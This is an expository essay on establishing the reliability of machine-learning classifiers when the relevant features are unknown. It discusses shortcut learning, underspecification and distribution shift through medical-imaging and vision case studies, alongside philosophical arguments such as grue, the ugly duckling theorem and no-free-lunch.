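# Establishing the reliability of machine learning when the relevant features are not known in advance

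## What it means for a learned system to generalise reliably

Machine learning builds software from examples. To make a junk email filter, for instance, someone collects a large number of messages, labels each one "junk" or "not junk", and runs a training procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its answers mostly match the labels. The trained model is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also gives right answers for inputs outside the examples. It generalises reliably when people can count on this across the whole range of inputs they mean to use it for.

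The standard check is the held-out test, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The developer splits the labelled data into two parts, using the first to choose a rule and the second to estimate its accuracy, which is the probability that the rule returns the right answer for an input drawn at random from the same source as the data. The second part has to stay untouched until the end, because a flexible enough model can fit its training examples perfectly and still learn nothing useful. A deep neural network, for example, will fit pure noise very well and then fail on the next sample. A developer who looks at the test data while choosing a rule gets an overly optimistic estimate, so strictly speaking each test set can be used only once. Holding out data for testing also leaves fewer examples for training.

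With enough test examples, the measured share of right answers will very probably be close to the true accuracy, if the inputs the system receives later follow the same distribution as the test data. A distribution is the pattern of how often each kind of input and answer occurs in a setting. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital. A distribution shift occurs when the distribution in use differs from the one in training. Grote and colleagues point out that the classical theory of learning gives no guarantee under such a shift.

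How much a shift harms performance depends on which features the learned rule uses. A feature is any property of an input that a system could use to reach its output, whether or not people have a name for it. In an email, it might be a word or the sender's address. In an image, it might be a shape, a texture, or a pattern of pixels too faint for people to see. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats features as characteristics of the data, entirely independent of the model, so a feature exists even if a given model ignores it. A relevant feature is one the system ought to rely on for its task. Deciding which features those are is difficult because, according to the same textbook, tasks are never inherent in the data and people always define them.

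### The X-ray example

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and half the patients have it. The classifier could use two features. One is lung opacity, a pale patch where a healthy lung would look dark. Opacity agrees with the diagnosis (present in the sick, absent in the healthy) in 90 percent of cases at every hospital. The other is a small marker that some scanners print at the edge of the image. Staff at the training hospitals send most suspected cases to a machine that prints it, so the marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95 percent of cases there. At other hospitals the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis, so it agrees in 50 percent of cases.

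One rule predicts pneumonia when there is opacity, and another predicts it when there is a marker. On a held-out test from the training hospitals, the first is 90 percent accurate and the second 95 percent, so the developer picks the second. The test was done correctly, since the marker rule is more accurate on that distribution, and a test set ten times the size would only make its lead more certain. But at a new hospital, the marker rule is right half the time, no better than chance.

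A good learner would not limit the damage by using both features, because the most accurate way to combine them on the training distribution is to follow the marker every time. Assume that the two features err independently. At the training hospitals they then disagree in 14 percent of cases: the marker alone is right in 9.5 percent (0.95 × 0.10), and the opacity alone is right in 4.5 percent (0.05 × 0.90). So when they disagree, the marker is right about two times in three.

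Including enough scans from other hospitals in the test set would change the ranking. If they made up a share *q* of the test scans, the marker rule would score 0.95 − 0.45*q*, and it would fall behind opacity once *q* passed one ninth. But someone has to think of collecting those scans, and they have to come from hospitals where the marker is not linked to the disease.

The link between marker and diagnosis is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but that the system should not rely on. A rule based on a spurious correlation is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its usual meaning, a rule that does well on standard tests and fails under more demanding conditions. The numbers above are invented, but the situation is common. *Look What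 the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, as a typical shortcut for classifiers meant to detect the collapse.

### When the test cannot separate the rules

In the X-ray example, the shortcut scores higher than the opacity at the training hospitals. If the marker instead agreed with the diagnosis in 90 percent of cases there, the same as opacity, then following the marker, following the opacity, and tossing a coin whenever the two disagree would all score 90 percent. The developer could not use the held-out test to choose between these rules, even though at a new hospital following the opacity would score 90 percent and following the marker 50 percent.

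This is underspecification, where many different learned rules fit the training and test data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguished it from what they called structural failure, where the spurious feature improves the test score, as the marker does in the original version of the example. They call a training pipeline (the model type, data and procedure together) underspecified if it could return many rules with near-equal error on the training distribution. Which rule it returns then depends on seemingly unimportant choices, such as the random numbers that the model starts from.

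The same paper gives a simple example from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Infections at first grow roughly exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. Many pairs of β and *D* fit the counts equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

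D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system many times, changing only the random seed. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. Accuracy varied more between copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. If the cause had been purely structural, all the copies should have failed in much the same way.

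The distinction affects how much test accuracy a fix would sacrifice. Under pure underspecification, one of the top-scoring rules is a good one, so steering the training towards it doesn't lower the test score. In the original X-ray example, however, a developer who insists on a rule based on opacity gives up five points of measured accuracy and has to explain why.

Since those experiments in 2020, the obvious response has been to test on shifted data as well, but a pass under one shift is weak evidence that a model will pass under another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models from two open families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The largest model of one family scored 96.1 percent on data like its training data, 86.0 percent on one shifted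 dataset and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing would give 50. Models that did better on one shifted dataset than their ordinary test scores predicted sometimes did better than predicted on another and sometimes worse, with no pattern that held across models. The models were small by current standards (at most 32 billion parameters) and saw at most 128 examples of the task, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

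### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses definitions from international standards to distinguish accuracy, reliability and robustness, which people often use interchangeably. Accuracy is closeness to the true values. Reliability is the ability to perform as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The guidance is now under revision.

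For a classifier one can be more concrete. Reliability is the share of correct outputs over a stated range of inputs, so it makes no sense to call a system reliable without giving the range. Robustness is how far performance stays stable when something specified changes. The two can come apart, as the X-ray rules and a coin toss show:

| Rule | Correct at training hospitals | Correct at a new hospital | Change |
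|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 95% | 50% | −45 points |
| Opacity | 90% | 90% | none |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | none |

The coin is as robust as the opacity rule, and useless. Robustness is worth asking about only once a system does well somewhere.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give the most careful account of the concept. They argue that "robust" on its own is incomplete, and that a claim of robustness has to name four things: a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (which changes count) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). The target is robust if no change to the modifier within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with target *T*, modifier *M*, domain *D* and tolerance α:

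*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α for every *m* in *D*

Here *d* measures distance, and "do" means setting the modifier to *m*, as in an experiment, and observing the effect on the target.

For the X-ray classifier, suppose the target is accuracy, the modifier is the hospital that supplies the scans, and the tolerance is five points. If the domain contains only the training hospitals, the marker rule passes. If it also contains one new hospital, the rule fails by a wide margin. The result depends on the domain, which the definition leaves to the user. Freiesleben and Grote acknowledge this. They think universal domains make little sense, because every model does badly on some distribution. The tolerance also depends on context, and should be much tighter for a clinical tool than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Every case inside the domain counts equally,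 however unlikely, so failure at a single hospital means the classifier is not robust, even if few patients go there.

They sort the threats to performance in use into four kinds:

- **Natural shifts.** Conditions change by themselves. A dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 and much weaker ones by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated.
- **Shifts the system causes.** If a hospital uses a model to decide who gets treated first, patients who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, and the model then faces a different population from the one in its training data.
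- **Shortcuts.** The model relies on a feature such as the printed marker, which predicts the answer only in the data at hand.
- **Deliberate attacks.** Someone alters an input to produce an error, for instance by adding noise that no person can see to a picture of a harmless mole, so that a classifier reports a malignant tumour with high confidence.

These items overlap, though they are listed separately. A shortcut does no harm until the data change, and a new scanner can break the marker rule but not the opacity rule. An attacker who knew about the marker could exploit the same shortcut by printing the marker on a healthy patient's scan.

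### The question

The X-ray case would be easy if the developer had a complete list of relevant features. The developer could cover the marker in every image and retrain, or shuffle the markers among the test scans and see whether the answers changed. D'Amour and colleagues call such checks stress tests, and they require someone to state beforehand how the output should behave. Nobody has a complete list of relevant features for images, text or behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to write down, which is why people turn to machine learning. It is also not always clear what would belong on the list. If the marker comes from a portable machine kept for patients too ill to walk, it carries real information about the patient, and a doctor might reasonably take it into account.

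The question is whether anyone can establish that a learned system is reliable without first saying which features are relevant. A system can be reliable without anyone having established that it is. The opacity rule, for example, would be right 90 percent of the time at the new hospital even if nobody had checked. The dispute is over what could justify someone in saying so before the system goes into use.

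There are five main answers. The sceptical view is that data alone cannot separate relevant features from spurious ones, so every claim of reliability rests on people's assumptions. The similarity view is that one should judge a system on inputs similar to the one at hand, which requires a rule for which inputs count as similar but no list of features. The testing view is that a large enough test on data representative of the intended use is sufficient, whatever features the system relies on. The causal view is that people can identify relevant features because their link to the right answer stays the same across environments, while spurious links vary. The inspection view is that people can look inside the trained model to find out which features it uses, and only then judge whether those features are acceptable.

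## Cases in which systems relied on irrelevant cues

Proponents of all five views accept that trained systems have scored well by relying on features unrelated to their task. Researchers have documented this in systems that use photographs, medical scans and laboratory measurements. Some researchers introduced the fault deliberately and others discovered it, which affects how much each case can prove.

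An older name for the problem comes from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that careful examination showed Hans was following the questioner's subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face. Hiding the face is a simple way to test whether the ability survives when only the suspected cue changes. Much of the later work on machines repeats this test in some form.

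### Early cases, 2016 to 2021

The best-known example in machine learning comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by an irrelevant cue. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

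The researchers then showed people ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. In the other two, it had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. More than a third of the people trusted the classifier. A little under half suggested that it might be using the snow, though everyone also suggested other patterns. Many people can therefore miss a cue even when it is visible. Trust dropped substantially once people saw which parts of each picture had led to the answer. The experiment can't show how often classifiers go wrong in this way, because the researchers introduced the snow cue themselves.

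Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, tested whether networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays stay accurate at hospitals that supplied no training data, which no earlier study of such networks had checked. They found that strong results on scans from the original hospitals could disappear at new ones. Part of their explanation resembles the invented marker example, except that nobody planted the cue. If a hospital uses one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients, pneumonia will be more common in scans from the first, and a network can gain accuracy by recognising the scanner. This can happen within a single hospital, so training and testing a network where it will be used may not prevent the problem. They recommended testing on scans from a varied collection of outside hospitals.

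*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained so that its answers would not depend on a suspected cue, the view position (whether the X-rays pass through the chest from front to back or back to front). It did better at outside hospitals than a standard classifier, which is decent evidence that the standard one had been using the view or something closely tied to it.

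*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined systems trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers in a hurry had often taken scans of infected patients from one set of sources and scans of uninfected patients from another. Anything that differed between the sources, such as the lettering at the edge of the image, then predicted the label. The resulting systems did very well on held-out scans from the same sources and much worse on scans from other hospitals. The paper also warned that an external test can miss a shortcut if the outside data contain it too.

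Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a cue that the makers of a popular benchmark had overlooked. They used heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's output. For one classifier that did well at recognising horses, the heat maps highlighted a line of text in the corner, a photo archive's tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer labelled the pictures "horse", and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled that picture "horse". The benchmark's test pictures also carried the tag, so the classifier's score did not reveal that it relied on this cue.

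*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that image classifiers often fail when familiar objects appear in unusual poses, but it did not identify any cue behind the failures. The classifiers had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was then the standard training set. The paper tested them on images generated from three-dimensional computer models of objects such as a fire truck. They readily recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified 97 percent of all possible poses, and a slight change of pose could cause an error.

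The 97 percent figure is not the error rate to expect in use, because the possible poses include a fire truck upside down or standing on its nose, which a camera in the street will seldom see. *Strike (with) a Pose* also tests whether the errors carry over between systems. Two other networks trained on ImageNet got wrong 99.9 percent and 99.4 percent of the poses that one network got wrong. If those two networks also fail on about 97 percent of all poses, nearly all of this overlap would arise by chance, and it would be weak evidence of a shared fault. An object detector trained on different photographs failed on 75.5 percent of the same poses, which suggests at least that the weakness is not peculiar to ImageNet.

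### The definition of shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by sorting the rules a system could learn according to the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training examples but fail on new data of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both the training examples and this held-out data, but fail on data from a different source or under harder conditions. The intended rule works in all of these cases.

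This definition uses a harder test instead of a list of relevant features, and someone has to think of that test. A developer who tested only on images of wolves in snow and huskies on grass would have no reason to call relying on snow a shortcut.

Grote and colleagues instead define a shortcut by its spurious correlation. They concede that outside textbook cases it can still be hard to tell whether relying on a given correlation threatens robustness or supports it, because people often know too little about what causes what.

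### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has moved towards cues that people would struggle to see. The most carefully measured case comes from photoacoustic imaging, where a machine sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that the tissue gives off. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) used calf images from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, which restricts blood flow to the legs. The images came from two machines of the same model. One had a few broken sensors, and on the other every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. Both defects leave streaks in the image.

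The team first tried to clean the images. They realigned the early sensors, filled in for the broken ones, reduced two kinds of noise and shifted each image so that the skin lay at the same depth. A statistical measure of how strongly the images depended on the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189. The same measure for the disease was 0.043, so even the cleaned images depended more on the machine than on the disease. A network trained to identify the machine did so perfectly, and almost perfectly when given only a patch three millimetres square, about 1 percent of the image.

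Next they trained networks to detect the disease, using 96 people at a time, 48 from each machine. By choosing who went into the training set, they controlled how closely illness went with one machine. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen healthy one, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Bender and colleagues give these scores in their supplement:

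| Ill people among the 48 on each machine, in training | Test data with the same link | Test data with no link | Test data with the link fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 30 and 18 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 36 and 12 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 48 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In the third row, a developer whose test data contained the same link would have measured 0.82 for the biased classifier and 0.76 for the one trained without any link, and so would have chosen the biased one. In the second row, the two classifiers score almost the same on matching data (0.77 against 0.76), so the test could not have distinguished them, yet the biased classifier drops to 0.59 when the link reverses. Heat maps are consistent with the classifier relying on the link. As the link in the training data grew stronger, the influential pixels moved away from the centre of the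 calf towards areas such as the space above the skin, which contains no tissue that could show disease.

The test set held only 64 people, so the individual scores are imprecise. The 95 percent interval around 0.34, for example, runs from 0.16 to 0.54. The researchers also created the link between machine and disease themselves. By their head counts, machine and disease were almost unrelated in the full set of patients. The two machines were different versions of the model, which may account for some of the difference between them. The disease is also hard to detect in these images while the machine is easy to recognise, which favours the shortcut. The experiment still establishes that the usual practice of pooling scans from machines of one model is less safe than it looks. If one clinic treats sicker patients than another, the link arises unintentionally.

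In the photoacoustic study, whether a network took the shortcut depended on its training data. A Case Western Reserve University study, described in Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (October 2026), varied the networks' earlier training instead. Redad Mehdi and colleagues trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns, which record how a material scatters X-rays. Both networks had already been trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained one of them on simulated diffraction patterns as well, then trained both on the same 250 real patterns.

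The two networks did about equally well on conventional tests. Robustness checks and maps of the influential pixels showed that the network without the simulated practice was using background texture and pixel noise, while the other was using the Bragg reflections, the peaks that a crystal's structure produces. This is close to pure underspecification in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, because a network could learn a good rule without losing test accuracy. The case is also unusual in that everyone in the field knows from physics that the reflections carry the information. The conventional tests still did not show that one of the networks was ignoring them.

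The third recent case involves image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a string of numbers that other software uses for searching or classifying. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) found that these numbers depend partly on the camera and on JPEG compression, a common method of shrinking image files. A search for similar pictures can therefore return different results depending on how the pictures were taken or saved.

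In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) then hypothesized that the sensitivity arises because subject and camera settings are correlated in the training data. In captioned pictures from the web, for instance, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test this, they randomly assigned each class of object in ImageNet one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings and recompressed the training photographs. They varied the share of photographs that used their class's combination from none to all.

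When compression was not linked to subject, the trained network's output held almost no information about the compression. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures compressed in the same way, but it fell on the original test pictures once the link was strong. The team also trained networks on web pictures chosen so that camera settings and subject were more closely linked than usual. These networks recognised subjects less well, and differences between cameras interfered more with matching pictures by subject. The natural links in ImageNet are much weaker than most of the artificial ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measure 0.047, and 0.067 in a larger version of the collection. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, as the hypothesis predicts, though their training also differed in minor ways.

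Stojnić and colleagues also tested remedies, which bear on whether irrelevant cues must be listed in advance. Blurring the training pictures, altering their colours and turning some of them grey made the network less sensitive to both compression and camera type. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches, which it had not trained on, rose from 26.4 to 30.0 percent. In a separate experiment, the team adjusted trained encoders using only information about JPEG settings, and this also made them less sensitive to resizing and camera type. Earlier research on visible cues, they note, had found instead that suppressing one shortcut made others stronger. The JPEG-based adjustment sometimes lowered accuracy on unusual pictures for encoders that were not very sensitive to begin with.

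### Whether anyone had named the cue beforehand

If reliability requires a list of irrelevant features, these cues should have been on one before the failures came to light. The record is mixed:

| Task | Cue | Had anyone named it before looking? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | Snow | Yes, the researchers planted it | Explanations of single answers |
| Pneumonia | Hospital, scanner, view | In broad terms | Tests at other hospitals |
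| COVID-19 | Source of the scans | In broad terms | Heat maps and outside tests |
| Horses | Photo archive's tag | No | Heat maps |
| Objects in odd poses | None identified | No | Images generated by computer |
| Artery disease | Machine | Yes, but not every trace of it | Training sets with a controlled link |
| Alloy phases | Texture and noise | Physics named the relevant signal instead | Robustness checks and pixel maps |
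| Everyday photographs | Compression, camera | As entries in the image file | Training sets with a controlled link |

A broad description of a cue can be more useful than a detailed one. People had long suspected that hospitals and machines leave marks on medical images. That was enough to design a revealing test, such as training on one hospital and testing on another, or varying the link between machine and disease, without knowing which pixels were involved. A list of specific features helped much less. Bender and colleagues listed known defects and corrected each one as well as they could, but a network could still identify the machine every time.

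The horse pictures and the odd poses are harder to address with a list of features, even a broad one. The archive's tag was visible in the horse pictures, which were part of a benchmark that many researchers had used for years. For the poses, no one has yet named a feature to put on a list, and researchers know only that the classifiers fail when an object turns.

We know of these cases only because somebody noticed them, which limits what we can infer from them. To notice a shortcut, a researcher needs a reason for suspicion, data in which the cue is missing, or a tool that points to it. Bender and colleagues observe that a bias can go unnoticed as long as the training and test data share the same link. A cue that no person can see, and that is present in every data set anyone has tried, would never be published. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent cues that people can see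 and name, so they are not good evidence that most shortcuts are of that kind.

Selection may also make shortcuts look more common in the literature than they are, because a researcher who finds a classifier using sensible features has little to publish. In three of the cases (the wolves, the artery disease and the compressed photographs), the researchers created or strengthened the link between the irrelevant cue and the label themselves. This is good evidence that a network will use such a link if it exists, but weak evidence about how often strong links occur in practice. Estimating how common shortcuts are would require drawing systems at random from those in use and examining them all in the same way, which none of these studies did.

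## The sceptical view that data alone cannot show which features matter

Most of the failures above came to light because somebody already suspected a problem, for instance that hospitals leave marks on their scans. The sceptical view holds that this is to be expected, because data record which features go together with which answers, but not which of those links a system ought to rely on. On this view, neither a larger data set nor a better training procedure can supply that information. The philosophical part of the argument dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and its best-known mathematical part from the 1990s.

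### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with an invented colour word, which Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, applies to machine learning. Pick some future time *t*. A thing is "grue" if somebody observes it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one of them is also grue. The same observations therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about every emerald that people first see after *t*. (No emerald changes colour in this story. The odd word only links a stone's colour to when somebody first sees it.)

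Grue can't be dismissed for looking more complicated than green, because which one looks more complicated depends on the starting vocabulary. The definition of "grue" mentions a time when we define it using "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" the more complicated word.

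The X-ray classifier from the first section also has a grue-like rival. The ordinary rule is "opacity means pneumonia", and the rival is "opacity means pneumonia at the training hospitals and good health everywhere else". The two give the same answer on every scan from the training hospitals, so a held-out test there cannot favour either. At a new hospital, the ordinary rule is right 90 percent of the time and the rival 10 percent. Nobody would propose the rival because of what people know about lungs, but the scans do not contain that knowledge.

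Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched in our language, because people have used it in many predictions that came true. Corfield thinks background knowledge matters too. Given what we know about minerals and light, an emerald's colour has no conceivable connection to the date on which someone first sees it. But we know that leaves change colour with the seasons, so nobody who sees green leaves from May to July expects them to be green in November.

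*Counterfactuals and Grue* defends a different answer, which appeals to what would have been true if the emeralds had not been examined. An examined emerald would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. A speaker of the grue language could insist on the reverse, but the paper argues that this challenge fails. Even if that is right, the answer depends on knowing that examining an emerald does not affect its colour, and a list of observed emeralds does not include that.

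### What "similar" leaves out

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, first published in 1970, Goodman argued against relying on the weaker assumption that new cases will be similar to old ones. Suppose someone measures the pressure and volume of a material several times and plots the results, which fall on a straight line. The next point might also fall on the line, but wherever it falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points, so it will be like them in that respect. The future is bound to resemble the past in some way, but a learner needs to know in which way.

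Goodman also gives the everyday example of bags at an airport check-in, which a bystander may group by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. In another of his examples, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red liquid, so the colourless pair look most alike. But one of the colourless liquids is water, the other is hydrochloric acid, and the red one is water with a drop of vegetable dye. Someone choosing what to drink would need to group the red liquid with the water.

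In Goodman's view, "is similar to" is little more than a blank that the speaker has to fill. Once it is filled, for instance with "weighs the same as", the word "similar" adds nothing. Goodman allows that laboratory methods can produce a good standard measure of a single quality, such as hue, if many of them give closely matching results. But this does not give a fixed measure of how alike two whole objects are, because the importance of each quality changes with the purpose.

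### The ugly duckling theorem

If we judge how alike two things are by counting all the properties they share, every pair is equally alike, so we cannot avoid choosing the respects in which to compare them this way.

Suppose scan A shows opacity and carries the marker, scan B shows only opacity, and scan C carries only the marker. These three scans form eight possible classes: the empty class, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. If membership of each class counts as a property, A and B share exactly two properties, membership of {A, B} and membership of {A, B, C}. A and C also share two, as do B and C.

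The same holds for any number of objects. Each of *n* objects can be in or out of a class, so there are 2ⁿ possible classes. If a class must contain two particular objects, each of the other *n* − 2 can still be in or out, so 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain both, whichever two objects one picks.

Satosi Watanabe called this result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans. Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that the theorem concerns everything one could truly say about a thing, so it does not require treating properties as collections of objects. A die can land in six ways, and there are 2⁶ = 64 possible descriptions of how it landed, such as "on an even number" or "on one or five". Any two different results share 16 of these descriptions, and each satisfies 16 that the other does not.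 They therefore share a third of the 48 descriptions that are true of at least one of them.

One objection is that most of these properties are artificial and should not count. Blumson tests several ways of shortening the list. Dropping only the properties that nothing has leaves the proportion at a third. The philosopher David Armstrong kept combinations such as "red and square" but excluded "red or square" and "not red". Blumson argues that under Armstrong's rules each thing has only one property, and no two things share it. These results show that pruning the list by logical form is harder than it looks, though they do not rule out every shorter list.

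Blumson's preferred solution is to keep all the properties and give some more weight than others. (A shorter list is the special case in which every weight is one or zero.) The three scans show how this breaks the tie. The class {A, B} contains the scans with opacity and {A, C} the scans with the marker. The table adds up the weights of the classes that each pair shares:

| Pair of scans | All classes weigh 1 | Opacity weighs 5, the rest 1 | Marker weighs 5, the rest 1 |
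|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The scans are the same in every column, so whether A is more like B or more like C depends entirely on the weights. Any measure of distance between inputs includes a choice of weights, and equal weights are a strange choice.

Philosophers disagree about where the weights come from. Goodman thought that importance shifts with every change of context and interest, while David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. If Lewis was right, relevance is not just a matter of opinion, but a learner would still need a way to find out which properties are more natural. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) presented a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and the grue emerald.

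### No free lunch

Similar reasoning applies to learning procedures. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses an example about oatmeal, adapted here. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose that these three features determine whether a bowl is tasty. Someone has tried every kind except the two that are hot and bright. The two hot, dull kinds were tasty and the four cold kinds were not.

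One learner goes by temperature and predicts that both remaining bowls are tasty. A contrary learner predicts that neither is. There are four ways the remaining bowls could turn out:

| Truth about the two untried bowls | Temperature learner correct | Contrary learner correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 100% | 0% |
| Only the smelly one tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Only the odourless one tasty | 50% | 50% |
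| Neither tasty | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Every other learner also averages 50 percent, because any prediction about a bowl is right in two of the four cases. The result would be the same with different bowls in the sample or different tastes.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a far more general version, which concerns the number of mistakes on inputs outside the training set. Loosely speaking, for any two learning procedures, the first does better under as many possible truths as the second does. This holds even for cross-validation, the standard practice of holding out parts of the data in turn and choosing the learner that does best on them. Over all possible truths, it has no advantage over "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the learner that does worst.

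Wolpert also showed that a low error rate, a large training set and a restricted family of rules do not together make low error on unseen inputs probable. The theorem depends on how errors are scored, though, and Wolpert found that some learners do have an advantage in advance under other methods, such as squaring the size of each error.

In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert proved that pure reasoning cannot justify inferring from a rule's fit to its training set that it will do well on new inputs. Anyone who uses such a rule in the real world is therefore assuming something about the physical universe, whether or not they state the assumption.

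### Whether a distribution has shifted

Corfield argues that developers must choose features even to claim that a system is reliable as long as the distribution does not shift, because whether it has shifted depends on that choice. For example, in a system that reads handwritten digits, the top left pixel might be dark in 80 percent of the training images and 20 percent of the test images. The distribution has shifted if the developer counts that pixel as part of the input, but the shift may disappear if the pixel makes no difference to the answer and the developer leaves it out.

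Conversely, one can add features. Every input arrives at some time and place, and training data cannot come from the future. If time and place count as part of the input, every use of a learned system involves a shift from its training data. People normally leave such features out without thinking about it, just as someone predicting running speed would use age, height and weight and ignore fingerprint patterns.

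The X-ray example works the same way. Suppose half the patients at a new hospital have pneumonia, as at the training hospitals. A developer who records only opacity and diagnosis will find the same distribution at the new hospital as at the training hospitals, because opacity and diagnosis are related in the same way everywhere. A developer who also records the marker will find a large shift, although both developers are describing the same patients correctly.

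Looking for a description under which the two data sets match does not solve the problem by itself. Corfield notes that throwing away every feature makes all inputs look identical, so the data sets match perfectly but the description is useless. Whether a feature can safely be ignored depends on background knowledge. People would be much less confident about ignoring the pixel if they saw the same numbers under meaningless labels.

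### The human step from test to use

In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky apply the argument to the held-out test. When a model reaches acceptable accuracy in a test, people put it to use. Spelda and Stritecky call this arrangement a contract between the people and the model. The test measures how well the model generalises from its training examples to new ones, but it does not measure the reliability of people's inference from the environment they tested to the one in which they will use the model.

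A developer who expects a model to work on new data because it passed its tests will find it hard to justify that expectation without arguing in a circle. Saying that the new data will follow the same distribution assumes the point at issue. Saying that earlier systems kept working after they passed their tests uses past success to predict future success, which is the kind of inference that needed justifying. This is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in 1739. Spelda and Stritecky argue that methods which look for relationships that stay the same across environments face it too, since they assume that new environments will stay within the variation already seen.

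People can often discover later that they were wrong, but Spelda and Stritecky are most concerned with cases where they can't. For example, radio telescopes provide sparse, noisy data about distant objects, and many different images fit those data. Software selects among the images based partly on its training on artificial pictures or pictures taken on Earth. Researchers who reconstruct ancient climates from ice cores and tree rings face a similar problem. Attackers create a different problem by deliberately changing the conditions to break whatever link the test relied on.

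The circularity is real, but it isn't specific to machine learning. Engineers face it too when they expect steel to be as strong next year as it was last year, and nobody concludes that all forecasts about bridges are equally good. A sceptical argument about learned systems in particular has to show that their assumptions are less well supported than those made in other fields. The hidden cues in medical scans are better evidence for that than Hume's problem is.

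### Learning relative to an assumed model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no learner works in every possible world, but deny that this makes all learners equally good. They object to the averaging in the no-free-lunch results. Giving the four outcomes for the oatmeal equal weight treats them as equally probable, and then the six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no good reason for this assumption, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

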